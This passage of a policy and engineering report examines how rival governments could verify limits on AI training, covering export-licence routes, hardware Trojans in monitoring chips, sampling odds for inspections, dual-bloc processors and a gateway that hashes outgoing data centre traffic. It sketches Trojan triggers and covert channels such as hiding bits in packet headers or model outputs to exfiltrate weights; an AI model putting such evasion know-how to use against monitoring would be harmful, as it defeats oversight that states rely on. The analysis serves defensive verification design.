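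BIS could write a license exception for AI verification, which would avoid separate applications. It already has similar exceptions for equipment that international inspectors use to check nuclear material and chemical weapons. The new exception could list the permitted technology, exclude details of the AI chip itself, and require each government to approve the participating laboratories.

BIS can act fast. The November rule took effect on the day it was published, before public comment. BIS could issue an exception as quickly, but the next administration could withdraw it just as fast. An exception would therefore be tolerable for a test project but a poor basis for devices that have to stay in service for years.

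A treaty could provide a firmer legal basis by requiring both governments to permit the exchanges needed for verification. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, and Congress might also have to change the laws on arms exports. Even after both governments sign, the exchanges may not begin at once. The United States and China signed an agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation in 1985, but American companies could not export reactors under it until President Clinton made the required certifications in 1998.

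Since 2011, annual spending laws have also barred the White House science office from using its funds for bilateral work with China, unless Congress authorises the work or the office first certifies that it poses no security risk. A programme run by another agency could avoid this clause, though members of Congress might then try to extend it to that agency.

China would have to give matching permission under its rules on state secrets, technology exports, cryptography and data, which several authorities administer. The agreement could make one office in each country responsible for collecting these permissions within, say, 60 days. It should also let engineers report flaws to both governments simultaneously, regardless of national disclosure rules. The permission should cover repairs and firmware updates as well as the first version, because otherwise a lapsed licence could leave a known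 flaw unpatched in 10,000 devices.

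## Checking the delivered hardware and reducing what must be trusted

Even if lawyers have cleared every transfer and both governments accept the monitoring device's design, inspectors still have to check whether the 10,000 devices that arrive at the data centre match it. They can open a random sample and compare the chips inside with the drawings. Engineers can also make this check less important by arranging the equipment so that neither government has to trust a processor the other made.

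### Where an altered chip can come from

A chip passes through many companies on its way to a data centre. Most chip companies, including Nvidia and AMD, don't own factories, according to *SALTY* (2025), a paper on finding malicious circuits with AI. Designers also buy circuit blocks from outside suppliers and rely on closed-source design software, which HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* describes as a source of risk.

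| Stage | Example of a malicious change | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchased design block | The supplier hides a circuit in a memory controller | Reading the block's source code, if the supplier shows it |
| Design software | The program adds a circuit while producing the layout | Checking the layout against the source with another company's software |
| Factory | An employee changes some of the transistors | Photographing opened chips and comparing them with the layout |
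| Packaging | A worker puts a different chip in the package | X-rays, or opening the package |
| Transport | A spy swaps finished devices | Seals and custody records |
| Update | The maker signs malicious firmware | A reproducible build and remote attestation |

A hardware Trojan usually has one part that waits for a signal and another that does the damage. In a monitoring device, a few hundred extra transistors could compare incoming data with a secret 64-bit number and stop the operation counter when the two match. Testing every possible value at a billion per second would take almost 600 years.

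NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the main risk of Trojans in design and manufacturing, and also considers adversaries who work together across different stages. A state could arrange this more easily than a criminal gang could, for instance by having one agent add a circuit at the factory and another ignore it at the testing company. As Ansari points out, a state that corrupted the design, factory or packaging could put a backdoor in an entire production run.

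### Why no single check is enough

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on chips, from design through manufacture, and the available countermeasures. It finds that no single technique gives enough protection.

Tests that are practical to run on every device tend to miss Trojans. Running a chip and checking its answers is quick, but it can't reveal a change that doesn't affect normal behaviour. X-rays can show some packaging problems. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), the more conclusive methods involve removing the package and examining the chip layer by layer. This takes expensive equipment, skilled analysts and a lot of time, and it usually destroys the chip, so laboratories reserve it for small samples and chips they already suspect.

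Even inspection under a microscope can miss a Trojan. Factories add traces of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how its transistors behave. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a factory could weaken a random-number generator by changing only the dopants, without adding a transistor or moving a wire. The generator's output then depended on 32 unknown bits instead of 128, so an attacker had to try only about four billion possibilities. The output still passed standard statistical tests.

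Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, describes such a change as nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. That seems too pessimistic, since Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues detected one that way in 2014, but inspectors have to know to look for it.

Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several checks and applying the strictest ones to the most critical chips. In the monitored data centre, the processor that holds the private key would warrant layer-by-layer inspection, but a cooling-fan controller might not. The researchers also want neutral third parties to do some of the checking, and ways for factories to share evidence without revealing trade secrets. But a user may have no reason to trust the third party, as Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* also points out. Two rival states would probably each insist on sending their own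 inspectors.

### Opening a random sample

Before anyone installs the devices, the two governments could check them as follows:

1. The supplier delivers all the devices to a guarded store and gives both governments a list of serial numbers.
2. The two governments generate a random number together, by the method suggested earlier for Dual_EC, and use it to choose the sample.
3. Inspectors from both sides test the chosen devices, strip the chips layer by layer and photograph each layer. Software compares the photographs with the layout.
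4. If the whole sample matches, technicians install the remaining devices under seal.

The governments should choose the sample only after the devices are in the store, because a supplier who knew the choice in advance could make sure those devices were sound.

Suppose a fraction p of the devices contain a Trojan. A device picked at random is sound with probability 1 − p. If the inspectors pick k devices, the chance that all of them are sound is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The chance of picking at least one altered device is therefore

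1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

If the Prover had secretly altered the monitoring devices on the roughly 1,300 chips that the forbidden training run needs, p would be 13%. A sample of 34 devices would then include at least one altered device with probability 1 − 0.87<sup>34</sup>, or about 99%.

| Altered devices among 10,000 | Chance of finding one with 34 samples | With 299 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 99% | Almost 100% |
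| 100 | 29% | 95% |
| 10 | 3% | 26% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 3% |

The formula treats the picks as independent, but inspectors never pick the same device twice, so the true chances of detection are very slightly higher. The size of the delivery hardly matters, so 299 samples would also give a 95% chance of catching a problem that affects 1% of a million devices. At $3,000 a device, the price assumed for the enclosure competition, 299 samples would cost about $900,000 before any laboratory work.

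Sampling helps the Verifier more than the Prover. The Verifier is looking for large-scale cheating, which requires many altered devices. The Prover fears a spying circuit, and Aarne and Petrie point out that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful model. With 299 samples, the Prover would have about a 3% chance of finding that device, so it needs some other protection, such as control over what leaves the building.

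Aarne and Petrie suggest inspecting one device in every thousand. They calculate that this would give a 63% chance of detecting tampering in a production run with 1,000 altered devices, since 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> is about 0.63. (They mislabel this in a footnote as the probability that no altered device is sampled.) In a delivery of 10,000, the same rate would mean ten inspections, with a 75% chance of finding at least one altered device if 1,300 were altered. A treaty would probably need a higher inspection rate.

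### When a clean sample misleads

Above all, these figures assume that inspectors recognise an altered chip once they have opened it. In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues tested this by comparing microscope images of four real chips with design files in which they had made 40 small changes. Their software found 37 of the changes, and the three it missed were all in the design files for the most advanced chip, made with a 28-nanometre process. A guarantee processor fast enough to monitor an AI chip would probably have much finer circuits than that.

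If inspectors recognise an altered chip with probability q, the chance of detection becomes 1 − (1 − pq)<sup>k</sup>. When q is 50%, the chance that a sample of 34 exposes at least one of the 1,300 altered devices falls from 99% to about 90%. The formula holds only if the misses are random. If a laboratory's method cannot detect a particular Trojan at all, the laboratory will miss it whether it opens 34 devices or 9,000.

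A forum post hosted by Flashbots, *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, proposes adding deliberately altered chips to the batch and committing in advance to which ones they are. Like the flaws planted to test code auditors, these chips would give a rough estimate of q, but only for the types of Trojan that somebody thought to plant. The post also warns that inspectors may be unable to identify a chip after partly destroying it, and that a dishonest laboratory could falsely report finding a Trojan. To reduce these risks, both governments could watch each inspection, photograph the serial number beforehand and keep the remains in joint custody.

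False alarms are probably a bigger problem than lies. Puschner and colleagues' software raised about 500 false alarms in 1.5 million small blocks of circuitry. By the same formula, if 1% of inspections ended in a false alarm, 299 inspections of a perfect delivery would have a 95% chance of producing at least one. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* calls for testing beforehand to learn what typical false alarms look like, and for an agreed procedure for tracing each mismatch to error or malice. One reader of the draft objected that a cheat could hide among the false alarms until the other side learned to ignore them.

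The inspectors also need a trustworthy layout for comparison. If the Trojan was already in a purchased design block, every chip will match the layout and the comparison will miss it. The Prover could also tamper with devices after the inspection, so the two states would need seals and further random checks for as long as the devices were in use.

Despite these weaknesses, sampling can still deter cheating. Cankaya's draft borrows the term "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell for a party that cheats only when the expected gain exceeds the loss from getting caught multiplied by the probability of getting caught. Even a 29% chance of getting caught might deter a state that would then lose the whole agreement.

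### Watching the factory

Aarne and Petrie would add checks during production. Representatives of each bloc would watch the factory, and its machines could not make any other design without their permission. A different organisation would test the finished chips, and the overseers would send each batch to a randomly chosen testing laboratory. They would also distribute the devices to customers at random, so nobody could direct a bad batch to a particular data centre. Aarne and Petrie think that even if these checks were imperfect, cheats would find other targets easier than the factory.

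Cankaya is far less hopeful, and in a draft calls mutual trust between rival nations in chips "borderline impossible". The disagreement is partly about time. Aarne and Petrie envision a permanent international body that can supervise production for years, while Cankaya wants equipment that states could install within weeks or months around chips they already own.

### A processor from each bloc

In Aarne and Petrie's redundant design, each of the two blocs supplies a processor, and the device locks if their outputs differ. For example, the American processor might count 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in a training run while a Trojan makes the Chinese one report 4 × 10<sup>23</sup>. To cheat undetected, a bloc would also need a matching Trojan in its rival's processor, so other countries could rely on the device too, as long as they believed the two blocs weren't colluding.

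The processors also have to fail in different ways. If both blocs started from OpenTitan's published code, their processors could share a bug and produce the same wrong answer, which the comparison would not detect. Nor does the comparison stop a processor from leaking secrets by radio.

Aarne and Petrie do not work out how to connect the processors. One difficulty is that two correctly working processors could produce different signatures for the same report if each generated its own random numbers, so the device would have to compare the reports before signing them. Ordinary faults would also cause lockdowns. If each of the data centre's 20,000 processors made one error every ten years, there would be about 2,000 lockdowns a year, or five or six a day. The two governments would need a quick way to restart a device without giving a cheater time to tamper with it.

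Aarne and Petrie use the rise in security costs from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price as an illustration, and it does not come from a prototype. For a $40,000 chip, security would cost $4,000 instead of $2,000, which would add $20 million for the whole data centre.

Both blocs still have to trust the enclosure and the circuit inside it that compares the outputs. If an American company supplied the circuit, a Trojan could make it accept the American output whenever the two differed. But a circuit that only compares two outputs can be far simpler than a guarantee processor, so inspectors could examine it more thoroughly.

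### The Secure Gateway Device

The Secure Gateway Device that Cankaya and colleagues propose for hashing a data centre's outside traffic avoids any processor both sides must trust. Suppose an American data centre is answering customers' questions and China is the Verifier. The answers leave in small packets of data, and the device handles them as follows:

1. A component called an active warden overwrites parts of each packet's header (its delivery information) where the Prover could hide a message.
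2. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
3. A processor that China trusts computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash towards the Verifier, on a separate optical fibre.
4. A passive splitter, which divides a beam of light without any electronics, gives the Americans a copy of that signal. They compute the hash themselves and check that nothing else is going out.
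5. American equipment re-sends the hash on its own schedule, in case the Chinese processor has hidden a message in the timing or the light. Another splitter lets China check that the hash is unchanged.

The headers matter because a sender can hide data in them. For example, a sender who picks between two port numbers, which are part of a packet's address, can hide one bit in each connection. At 1,000 connections a second, this comes to about 10 megabytes a day.

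The warden replaces such choices with random numbers, but anyone who controlled those numbers could use them to send messages. The two sides therefore generate them jointly, much as they would to choose a sample of devices. Each side supplies a string of bits, and the device writes 0 where the two strings agree and 1 where they differ, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Both sides can use splitters to confirm that the warden uses the agreed numbers.

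China cannot read the data from a hash, but it can later challenge one. The Americans would then have to bring the original data to a secure facility, which re-runs the work and checks whether it produces the same hash. Cankaya and colleagues apply the same sampling formula to these challenges. If the Americans misreported 0.1% of their records, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing it.

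The Americans have to keep the data in case of a challenge. The monitored data centre would need about 126 petabytes of storage a year, or roughly €2.3 million of hard drives, if we scale down Cankaya and colleagues' worst-case estimate for 100,000 chips. Each hash also has to cover enough text. If it covered only one word fragment, without adding something unpredictable such as the time, China could hash all 200,000 or so possible fragments and find the one that matched. Cankaya and colleagues suggest combining at least ten fragments in each hash.

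In this design, each government relies on its own processors and checks the data that the other government's processors send. The simple optical parts are the only ones both governments must trust, and either could take a splitter to a laboratory to confirm that it contains no logic. The processors could be FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. A factory would find it hard to plant a useful Trojan in an FPGA because it wouldn't know in advance where the important circuits would be.

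### Assumptions the gateway has yet to test

Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the complete system still needs practical testing. Their Python simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. But stock exchanges and military networks already use similar components at high speeds, so speed is probably not the main obstacle.

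A bigger assumption is that information can leave only through the gateway. The Prover might instead send it by radio, through the power lines or even as changes in heat. Cankaya and colleagues assume that somebody monitors the site well enough to prevent this, but don't design the monitoring. Their proposal therefore moves much of the security work from chips to guards, cameras and searches for hidden cables. The cameras contain processors too, so the two governments would also have to decide whose cameras to trust.

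The Prover could also hide information in the AI's answers. Re-running a language model may not reproduce every word, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this variation could conceal about 0.1 bits per word fragment. At 2,000 fragments a second from each of 10,000 chips, a cheat could send out 2 million bits a second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in about 46 days. They expect exact re-running to remove most of this hidden capacity, and some inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. Another reader of Cankaya's draft pointed out that training is harder to repeat exactly.

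Even a perfect gateway would only make it difficult to get the results of a forbidden training run out of the building, not stop the run. To detect the run, the Verifier would need other evidence, such as data from taps on the links between the chips or measurements of how busy the chips were.

The facility that re-runs the work is another problem, because it must handle the Prover's models and customer data. In Cankaya's draft, each government brings a small, trusted controller that directs fast but untrusted AI chips. The controller gives these chips the inputs but not the Prover's claimed answer, so a rigged chip cannot simply copy it. The two governments then compare their results before anything leaves the facility. Leaking even a few bits could be serious, but the facility might need only three racks, which are much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

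### How much the origin of the hardware still matters

| Approach | What both sides still have to trust | If the design is open | If a government classifies it | If rivals develop it jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The layout used for comparison and the inspectors' ability to spot changes | Each rival can compare samples with the layout | Without the layout, a rival can only check that the samples are alike | Each rival can compare samples with the layout |
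| A processor from each bloc | The specification, comparing circuit and enclosure | More people can look for shared flaws | Each bloc can keep its own processor secret, but not the shared parts | Most useful for the shared parts |
| Secure Gateway Device | The optical parts, the site monitoring and the rules for re-running work | Everyone can check the rules for changing and hashing packets | Each side can keep its own processors secret | Most useful for the site monitoring and re-running facility |

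A chip's origin matters most under random sampling, because inspectors cannot recognise a Trojan without knowing what the chip should look like. If each bloc supplies a processor and their outputs must agree, a government can accept a foreign processor whose design is secret, but it still needs the enclosure and the circuit that compares the outputs to be open or jointly designed.

In theory, the gateway does the most to reduce what must be trusted. An American laboratory could even classify its hash processor, because a Chinese Prover could check every hash it produced. But classifying it would gain the Americans little, since the hashing method has to be public and the processor would sit in a Chinese building. The two governments would still have to design the site monitoring together, which the gateway depends on most.

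## Choosing a path for each component and ordering the work

A programme can develop different components of the monitoring device in different ways. Aarne and Petrie would adapt existing firmware and chip logic, but think rivals may need to design a new enclosure together. Engineers could plausibly adapt existing chip logic for the guarantee processor's root of trust, but would have to create most of the processor's other circuits.

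### A path for each component

The table applies this approach to the rest of the programme. The preferences are judgements for a case where two rivals, such as the United States and China, are willing to talk but don't trust each other.

| Component | Open | Classified | Joint | Preference | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Anyone can object, but the rival has no vote | The rival suspects hidden purposes | Both sides settle what words like "training" mean | Joint, then published | Each government keeps attacks it knows about only from spies in its own test plan |
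| Chip logic | The rival can simulate and search the circuits | Tolerable only if the other side can check every output | Slower, and passes on chip-design skills | Open | Circuits that depend on an AI chip's confidential manual need supervised review |
| Firmware | Anyone can rebuild it and compare hashes | Every update reopens the argument | Useful for approving updates | Open | Code that a supplier won't publish needs supervised review |
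| Enclosure | Drawings help attackers | The Prover can open one anyway, and the rival can't judge the design | Each side can question every choice | Joint, published after the first attacks | If talks collapse, each bloc makes the enclosures for the other's chips |
| Keys | Publishing the procedure is safe, but publishing a private key is fatal | One government could forge reports or block updates | Neither government can act alone | Joint control under a published procedure | If each bloc supplies a processor, each keeps its own signing key |
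| Manufacture | Outsiders can look for gaps in the procedures | The rival can only sample the results | Inspectors from both sides watch the factory | Joint oversight | The first devices may come from an ordinary factory, with heavier sampling |
| Weakness reports | Immediate publication helps cheats | One government could exploit what it knows | Both can plan repairs and extra inspections | Both governments at once, then the public after a repair | If nobody can repair a flaw, the details wait until new devices replace the old ones |

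The choice is hardest for the enclosure. Aarne and Petrie point out that the main attackers of factory oversight would be the participating states, which would already know how it worked. Secrecy would therefore mostly shut out independent experts who might find weaknesses. The same applies to a jointly designed enclosure, because both governments already have the drawings. Withholding the drawings from everyone else gives some protection against thieves and third countries, but the programme probably needs that protection only until it has fixed the first round of flaws.

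Keys don't fit neatly into any of the three paths. Each device could create its private key by combining secret random numbers from both governments, so that neither government learns the key. The governments could also require both their signatures on every firmware update, but then either could block a repair. They should agree beforehand on what happens to a device with outdated firmware. For example, the Verifier could stop relying on the device's reports while the AI chip keeps running.

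### How early choices limit later ones

A programme can't undo publication, so if it publishes an enclosure drawing in month 3 and a laboratory finds a gap in the sensors in month 9, the only remedy is to change the enclosure.

Starting in secret seems to keep more options open, but declassifying a design later doesn't remove suspicion about how it was developed. The government could reduce this problem by publishing a hash of its design records every week from the start. When it later released the records, anyone could check that they hadn't been changed since they were hashed. But the hashes couldn't rule out that the engineers had kept a second set of records.

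Joint work can stop at any time. In 1992 the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR and a Russian partner set up a group of seismometers at Apatity, in north-west Russia, and began exchanging data. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna report in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the data from Apatity stopped in September 2020, after new Russian regulations banned sending such recordings abroad. NORSAR still had its own stations. There would be no such fallback if only one Chinese or American factory could make a part of a monitoring device, so each side should be able to make every part.

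These limits suggest the following order:

1. Agree on the requirements, and on the rules for reporting flaws before any laboratory has a flaw to report.
2. Apply for export licences straight away, so that the lawyers and engineers can work at the same time.
3. Publish early drafts of the chip logic and firmware, while objections are still cheap to deal with.
4. Design the enclosure together, let both sides attack complete prototypes, and then publish the drawings.
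5. Choose the factory once the design is stable, and create the keys last, inside the finished devices.

If the rival refuses to take part in the first step, the programme can publish draft requirements and start on the firmware alone. It should delay the enclosure as long as possible, because the rival's absence would do the most harm there.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

Rivals can begin this work long before they agree on a treaty. From 1976 to 1996 the Group of Scientific Experts, mostly seismologists, met in Geneva to design a network that could detect underground nuclear explosions. The network became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 10 September 1996, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026).

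The idea came from two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, who left an expert meeting in 1973 convinced that occasional meetings would achieve little. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), the United States, India and Japan sent experts to the first session in August 1976, the Soviet Union and Britain joined within about a year, and China was taking part by 1986. The Conference on Disarmament, the group's parent body, recorded experts from Iran and Pakistan at a session in 1991.

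Dahlman (2013) reports in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* that the group met for only four weeks a year, but hundreds of people worked on stations and software in their own countries. It had only two chairmen in 20 years, and Dahlman was the second. By 1978 it had settled on the basic design, with more than 50 stations, a system for exchanging data and international centres to process it. It then ran three large tests.

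| Test | Participation | Data exchanged | Data centres | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Brief readings | Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, near Washington | Equipment and standards needed more work |
| April to June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | Readings and some full recordings | The same three and Canberra | One centre would work better than several |
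| January 1995 to early 2000 | 60 countries by the end, with 43 main and 90 auxiliary stations | Continuous recordings from the main stations, others on request | Arlington | A working system, with software that the treaty organisation in Vienna took over |

A brief reading gave a vibration's arrival time and strength. The data centre compared the arrival times from several stations to estimate where the vibration started. Full recordings helped analysts correct these estimates.

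The tests exposed problems before diplomats could write them into a treaty. In 1991 four centres analysed the data separately and took turns merging their results into one list. The experts then chose a single centre for the final system. Ringdal and colleagues report that it had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year. Even without adjusting for inflation, that annual cost equals what Ammann and Dalrymple propose to spend over three years on a guarantee processor and enclosure.

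Most of the vibrations came from natural earthquakes, so a country could show that its stations worked without revealing anything about its weapons. AI researchers could get a similar benefit by testing monitoring devices on public models and data. But the seismologists had an easier job because they could record explosions from other countries.

### Did the experts' work lead to the treaty?

The experts' work influenced the treaty's content. Under the negotiating mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, diplomats had to take the work into account, and the 1978 design became the basis of the treaty's monitoring network. Ringdal (1996), the experts' scientific secretary, gave their work much of the credit for making seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four technologies.

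It is much harder to show that the treaty would not have happened without the group. In 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War had already outlined a technical plan for a network of about 180 monitoring posts, but their governments couldn't agree on the other terms of a ban. Nobody built the network, and the partial test ban of 1963 left out underground tests.

Politics also drove the technical work. For years the Soviet Union and its allies wanted the group to move slowly. In July 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet ambassador proposed making much more use of full recordings. By 1993 the United States and Russia had paused nuclear testing, and the Geneva conference had decided to negotiate a ban. The group's third and largest technical test began after that decision, so the prospect of a treaty helped bring it about.

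The treaty's other three technologies provide a rough comparison, since none had a similar group behind it. They detect radioactive material, underwater sound and very low-pitched sound in the air. Dahlman says two of the methods, detecting low-pitched sound and detecting radioactive gases, were in their infancy during the negotiations. Diplomats included them anyway, which suggests that governments will accept some immature technology if they want a treaty.

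Taking part in the technical work didn't guarantee support for the treaty either. India had sent experts since the first session but blocked consensus on the text in August 1996, mainly because the nuclear powers would not commit to a timetable for disarmament. The treaty's supporters took it to the General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3. It is still not in force because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not.

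The group probably saved governments time once they wanted a ban. Even this modest conclusion relies heavily on accounts by members of the group, including Ringdal, Dahlman and Console.

The group's limited purpose made it easier for governments to join. Dahlman says they saw its work as neither a substitute for negotiations nor a promise to start them. Brazil and Norway have proposed a similar group on verifying nuclear disarmament, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*. The United States and China could set up a group for AI monitoring on the same terms, without first agreeing to any limits.

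### One programme with two timelines

Suppose an American programme starts in January 2027. It can either build a classified prototype quickly and then try to persuade China to accept it, or follow the preferences in the component table by publishing the firmware and chip logic and designing the enclosure jointly. All the durations below are assumptions.

| Step, in months | Classified first | Open and joint |
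|---|---|---|
| Agree on requirements with China and obtain licences | 0 | 9 |
| Build a working prototype | 18 | 36 |
| Declassify enough to show China | 6 | 0 |
| Chinese examination | 24 | 6 |
| Changes that China requests | 18 | 6 |
| Make and check the first 10,000 devices | 12 | 12 |
| **Time to a prototype** | **18** | **45** |
| **Time to an accepted device** | **78** | **69** |

The classified prototype is ready in July 2028, 27 months before the open and joint one. But China accepts the open and joint device in October 2032 and the classified one in July 2033. Chinese engineers have already studied most of the open and joint design by the time its prototype works. They start from nothing with the classified design and are more likely to demand major changes.

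The classified plan would finish first if China needed less than 15 months to examine the classified device, instead of 24. In one precedent, Russia spent 30 days examining Sandia's new radiation detector for New START. At about that speed, the classified plan would take 55 months and finish 14 months ahead of the other plan. In another, the British centre in Banbury needed about six years to match one Huawei product to its source code. At that speed, the classified plan would take 126 months. A monitoring device with frequent firmware updates looks more like Huawei's equipment than like a radiation detector, although careful design could make it easier to examine.

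The open and joint plan would also lose its lead if its prototype was more than nine months late. Waiting for the 52-month enclosure competition could use up seven of those months, though the attacks during the competition might shorten the final examination. The Group of Scientific Experts took more than 18 years to get from its first session to a continuously operating network, though it had no deadline for most of that time.

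A political crisis could delay either plan, because even the classified one needs Chinese cooperation once the prototype is finished. There were four crises between 1999 and 2023, or 0.16 a year. At that rate, an average of 0.76 crises would occur during the open and joint plan's 57 months before production, and 0.56 during the classified plan's 42 months of examination and changes. If each crisis stopped work for a year, the open and joint plan would lose about nine months and the classified plan about seven. The open and joint plan would still finish six or seven months earlier.

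Neither timeline is especially pessimistic. *Verification for International AI Governance* judges that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Both timelines also assume that China eventually agrees, which is less certain for a device it did not help design.

The better plan also depends on when the two governments want an agreement. If they began serious talks in January 2029, the classified prototype would be six months old and the joint one would exist only in parts. Baker and colleagues warn that early investment, pilots and attacks by friendly testers will determine whether governments find a few immature options or many tested ones. Negotiators in a hurry might accept the classified device temporarily and rely more on human inspectors. Aarne and Petrie expect the first devices to be improvised and doubt that states would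 accept them for long, because worries about possible attacks would grow.

A government with enough money could run both a classified project and a joint one. The classified team would learn which sensors and circuits work, and would have a device ready for an emergency. But it should pass an idea to the joint team only if it can give a technical reason that China can check. Otherwise the secret prototype could make China suspicious of the joint device too.

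### Signs that a rival will accept the device

The programme can't wait six years to find out whether China will accept the device. Friendly statements are weak evidence because they are easy to make, so planners should look for actions that take effort or give up an advantage.

Independent rebuilds are the easiest to observe. Within a few weeks of each firmware release, a Chinese laboratory should be able to publish a matching hash. A matching hash would be only weak evidence of acceptance, since a state that wanted to learn how to cheat would also study the code. But if no Chinese laboratory has announced a rebuild after a year, the programme should ask why.

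Attack reports are better evidence, because a state that reports a way to forge evidence gives up the chance to use it. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting security researchers obtain randomly chosen sample devices, which would let laboratories in both countries attack the same hardware. Suppose other laboratories find 20 serious flaws in one version. If a Chinese laboratory independently reports 12 of them, China is probably taking the work seriously. If it reports only one, it may lack skill or be keeping the rest for later use.

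A rival's requests for changes are also encouraging, as when the Soviet Union asked for full recordings in 1986. An official who wants a different report format is probably thinking about how the device would work in practice. Requests can also be a way to stall, so the programme should record the reason for each one and whether a fix settled it. The two sides are getting closer if, say, China has made 40 requests, 35 are settled and the rest are minor, but not if every fix leads to a broader objection or China won't say which test result would satisfy it.

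Whom the rival sends also matters. For many years Soviet experts did not attend technical workshops outside Geneva, but in May 1987 several spent four days at NORSAR, including Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's atomic energy minister. The programme should treat it as a warning sign if China sends only diplomats, or if its engineers stop coming without explanation.

The best sign of trust would be for China to pay for some of the devices and install them in its own data centres before any treaty requires it. This would show that Chinese engineers trust the devices near their own secrets, but it would be weaker evidence that they believe the devices' reports from American data centres.

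The programme could schedule a review for month 24. If Chinese laboratories have rebuilt the firmware by then but have neither reported a serious flaw nor requested a change, the programme should delay spending on factories until it understands why. Meanwhile, it could offer the laboratories sample devices and ask which parts they would refuse to install.
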